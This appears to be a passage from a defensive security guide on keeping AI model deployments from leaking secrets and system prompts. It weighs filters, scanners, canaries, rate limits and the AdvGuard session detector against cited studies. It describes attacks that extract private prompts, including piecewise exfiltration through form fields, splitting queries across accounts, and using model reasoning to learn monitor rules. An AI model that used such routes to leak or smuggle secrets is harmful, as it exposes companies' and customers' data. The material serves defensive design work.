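A filter that compares text can miss a secret that the model has reworded, translated or encoded, as *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) points out for exact matching.

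#### Secret scanners

A scanner that checks only a string's format can't distinguish a working key from one the model made up or an example copied from a manual, so it would flag all three.

The support company could avoid most such mistakes for its own keys by storing a hash of each key in the filter. The scanner would find strings that look like keys and compare their hashes with the stored ones. An invented key would then raise no alarm, and a thief who copied the filter's list would get no usable keys. This wouldn't help with a password that a customer had typed into a chat, because the company has no list of such passwords.

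#### Exact matching

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a login token, into Gemini 2.5 Pro's private prompt. They turned off the model's built-in safety filters and had an AI attacker send ten messages per round, using the replies to write the next ten.

Four of the defences tested relied on the model to follow instructions, and all of them broke, the weakest in round 49 and the strongest in round 277. A check on incoming messages broke in round 39. But a filter that blocked any reply containing part of the prompt had no recorded leaks in three runs of 500 rounds. A combination of all the defences also had none.

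This result is weaker than it looks because the filter blocked the same things that the test counted as leaks. Deep and colleagues counted a leak only if a reply contained a secret, the assistant's name or at least seven consecutive words from the prompt, so the filter could hardly have failed. They acknowledge that the filter and the scoring miss the same kinds of leak. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security tests for AI systems.

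The experiment is better evidence about how long a test needs to run. With security rules at both ends of the prompt, the model leaked in 0.4% of attempts over 25 rounds and never revealed a secret. Over 277 rounds, the rate rose to 3.8% and the model revealed all three secrets. A company that ran only a short test could easily have concluded that the defence worked.

#### Matching by meaning

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* measured leaks by meaning as well as wording. With no defense in place, two automated attacks on four small open models obtained an exact copy of the prompt in 73% to 95% of cases. A filter that removed the prompt's text from replies cut this to between 0% and 19%. But the recovered text still scored 0.33 to 0.63 for similarity of meaning to the prompt, compared with 0.81 to 0.99 without the filter. Text that scores 0.33 may share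 little more than the prompt's topic, but text that scores 0.63 could well contain a usable rule.

The study of skill stealing proposes checking both wording and meaning. Its filter protects *skills*, which are packaged instructions for AI agents. It blocks a reply that contains more than 80% of the skill's wording, or that a second model estimates reveals more than 60% of the skill's content.

Those thresholds suit a developer worried about a competitor copying a whole skill, but they would protect fraud rules badly. If the support company has 20 rules of similar length, a reply that discloses one gives away about 5% of the text and would pass both checks. The company would have to compare each reply with each rule separately, which would catch more leaks but also block more legitimate replies that happen to mention something in a rule, such as a recent change of address.

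The second model also needs protection because, like any other monitor, it has sensitive information (some description of the secret it must recognise) and reads text that an attacker may have influenced. The company can limit the damage by restricting the model's output to "release" or "block".

#### What testing can't establish

A company whose tests find no leaks might hope to do without a filter. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how reliable such tests are. They trained language models to memorise made-up 16-character secrets, giving 48 model-secret pairs, and tried 4,096 prompts on each pair. In 30 of the pairs, the model leaked the secret in response to at least one prompt.

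A random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak for an average of 41% of those 30. Where only one of the 4,096 prompts caused a leak, a tester would have needed to try 3,892 to have a 95% chance of finding it. A real attacker could also try more than 4,096 prompts.

If a filter replaces every reply it flags as a leak with the same harmless message, it will block those leaks whatever the prompt. Testing can't guarantee this, because it covers only the prompts that were tried. Leaks the filter fails to detect can still get through.

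Blocking a reply can also reveal information. If a customer gets the assistant to repeat a guess and the filter blocks the reply, the customer learns that the guess was probably right. This is a password check in Smith's sense, so it poses little risk to a random key but could expose a PIN.

### The false-alarm problem

Even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when leaks are rare. Suppose that 5 of the support company's 50,000 daily replies contain a secret. A filter that catches 99% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies would produce

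0.99 × 5 ≈ 5 true alarms

0.005 × 49,995 ≈ 250 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 51 would be real. At two minutes each, reviewing the alarms would take eight and a half hours a day. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could wrongly flag at most about one harmless reply in 10,000.

Current tools can wrongly flag far more than 0.5% of harmless messages. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* tested detectors that read incoming messages, where false alarms are calculated the same way. LLM Guard, an open-source tool, wrongly flagged between 0.68% and 7.01% of harmless messages, depending on the test, which would mean 340 to about 3,500 false alarms in 50,000 messages. Meta's PromptGuard wrongly flagged 3.35% to 12.51%. The harmless messages came from public collections of school mathematics problems, film reviews and similar text, so a company would need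 to measure the rate on its own traffic.

A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. If the company passes the 255 flagged replies to a slower filter that wrongly confirms 2% of harmless ones, about five remain. This assumes the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If both mistake long order numbers for keys, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors.

The company can also mask the suspicious string instead of blocking the whole reply. Blocking 250 harmless replies a day would leave 250 customers without an answer, whereas masking would let them read the rest. The company could reserve human review for strings that match one of its own keys. Masking is less useful for a leaked fraud rule, because the filter may not be able to tell where the rule begins and ends.

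### Every place a model can write

A filter on an assistant's chat replies doesn't protect its other outputs. The security company Praetorian tested an assistant that helped administrators add users and search for devices. The assistant sorted each request into one of a few types and filled in a form. In the chat, it could only return a fixed sentence asking the user to check the details.

Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* describes how testers asked an AI assistant to add a user and put part of its private prompt in the email field. The assistant complied, while the chat displayed its usual fixed sentence. The field held only about 100 characters, so the testers requested one piece at a time until they had the whole prompt. The device search box leaked in the same way.

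The fixed sentences did what the developers intended, but the form fields were also outputs. At the support company, the outputs include links, images, error messages, alerts to staff, log entries and the names of saved files. The earlier cases of EchoLeak and Gemini Cloud Assist showed how links and images can carry data to an outsider. The limit from quantitative information flow gives the company a way to compare such places:

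| What the model can choose | Most bits it can carry |
|---|---|
| A reason code from a list of 16 | 4 |
| A refund of any amount from $0.01 to $200.00 | 14.3 |
| An email address with 20 lowercase letters before a fixed company name | 94 |
| A 100-character field that accepts 64 different symbols | 600 |

If one reply contains several free choices, their bits add up. For example, 18 harmless-looking refunds could carry a 256-bit key if the amounts can be chosen freely.

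Praetorian recommends validating every field, for example by accepting only valid email addresses in an email field. This would have stopped the attack Praetorian describes, though the table shows that a valid address can still carry a good deal of information. A stricter rule would accept an address only if the user typed it in their request or it already appears in the company's records. Similarly, the support company's software could calculate the refund from the order, so that the model decides only whether to pay it.

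An alert that only staff can read needs less restriction than a message to the customer, provided it shows plain text without clickable links.

### Limits on the number of replies

A narrow reply format is more useful when the company also limits how many replies an attacker can collect. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) gives the general rule that if a secret contains *H* bits and each reply leaks at most *ℓ* bits, an attacker needs at least *H*/*ℓ* replies to recover it. Many harmless-looking replies can add up to the whole secret.

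Suppose the support company allows each account five refund claims a month. With three possible verdicts, an attacker would need at least 33 accounts to extract a 256-bit key within a month. If the monitor returned a score from 0 to 100, eight accounts could be enough. Each claim also needs a real order, which makes the attack expensive.

The limit applies to each account, but the leaks add up across accounts. The company issues up to 50,000 verdicts a day, so it can't keep the total leak below 256 bits. It relies for protection on the difficulty of running many accounts. It should replace any exposed key long before one person could plausibly collect enough verdicts, but it can't replace a customer's medical history.

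The gateway can also look for a suspicious series of messages. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* proposes a tool called AdvGuard, which works in stages:

1. A small model checks each message and blocks obvious attempts to extract the prompt.
2. The tool links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough.
3. A statistical test picks out unusually large groups of linked messages.
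4. Another model examines the pattern of links and decides whether the group looks like an attack or like ordinary work, such as repeated edits to one document.

AdvGuard blocks the rest of a session when it detects what looks like an attack. It caught 91% to 100% of attack messages, with a false-alarm rate of at most 3.4%, and added an average of 33 milliseconds per message. PromptGuard caught only about 35% of attack messages written by an AI agent trained to write them.

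The group analysis starts only once a group contains 30 messages, and it doesn't connect sessions from different accounts. An attacker could therefore avoid it by spreading the work over several accounts, although the first stage would still check each message. AdvGuard's developers ran the comparison themselves and left the competing tools at their standard settings.

### Canaries as tripwires

A canary, which is a fake key that sets off an alarm when anyone tries to use it, can reveal a leak that the company's filters missed. The company could put one in the monitor's prompt, another in the gateway's settings and a third in the log. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use these keys, so the alarm should go off by mistake far less often than a filter. Each key is different, so the alarm also shows where the intruder found it.

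In the earlier example, a thief who copied the company's whole log would find about 300 real passwords. If the company had planted 300 fake ones that looked the same, each password the thief tried would have an even chance of setting off the alarm. The chance of trying ten without doing so is about

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

The alarm comes after the leak, so the company still has to replace the real secrets. The tests of outside providers showed that stealing a key doesn't set off an alarm unless the thief uses it.

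Some tools use canaries differently, putting a random word in the private prompt and searching each reply for it. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested this feature in the open-source tools Vigil and Rebuff, using 11,000 messages that reliably made an assistant reveal its instructions. They concluded that neither tool's version was effective at detecting the leaks, and proposed improvements to the design.

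A model can repeat the rules without repeating the random word. A planted key avoids this problem because a thief has a reason to take it.

### What unexplained verdicts cost

A bare verdict is the safest reply but the least helpful. If the company refuses an honest customer's claim without explanation, the customer can't tell whether to send a photograph, correct an address or give up. Some will contact the company again, and staff will then have to find out what the monitor decided and why.

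Explanations also help attackers. In Kaneko and Baldwin's tests, letting the attacker see the probability the model gave to each token cut the number of queries needed from about a thousand to about a hundred, and letting them read the model's full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. The tests covered several kinds of attack, most of them unrelated to fraud rules, but they suggest that showing customers a monitor's reasoning could let attackers discover its rules with far fewer queries.

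A short list of reason codes is a reasonable compromise if the company chooses the codes carefully. A fraudster refused with the code "Second claim within 30 days" would learn the rule from that one refusal. With "Please send proof that you returned the item", an honest customer would know what to do next, and the company would reveal much less. The company would have to use each code for several rules, or customers could soon work out which rule it stands for.

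Staff need more detail than customers do. A reviewer who sees only "refuse" has to read the whole conversation and check the account, and may start approving the monitor's verdicts without looking. If explanations save four minutes on each of 255 daily alarms, they save 17 hours of work a day.

The company can give customers and reviewers different outputs. The customer gets a verdict and a code, while the explanation appears as plain text on a separate page that only reviewers can open. The explanation may still mislead a reviewer if the claim contained planted instructions, so the page should also show facts from the company's own records, such as the order date and the number of earlier claims.
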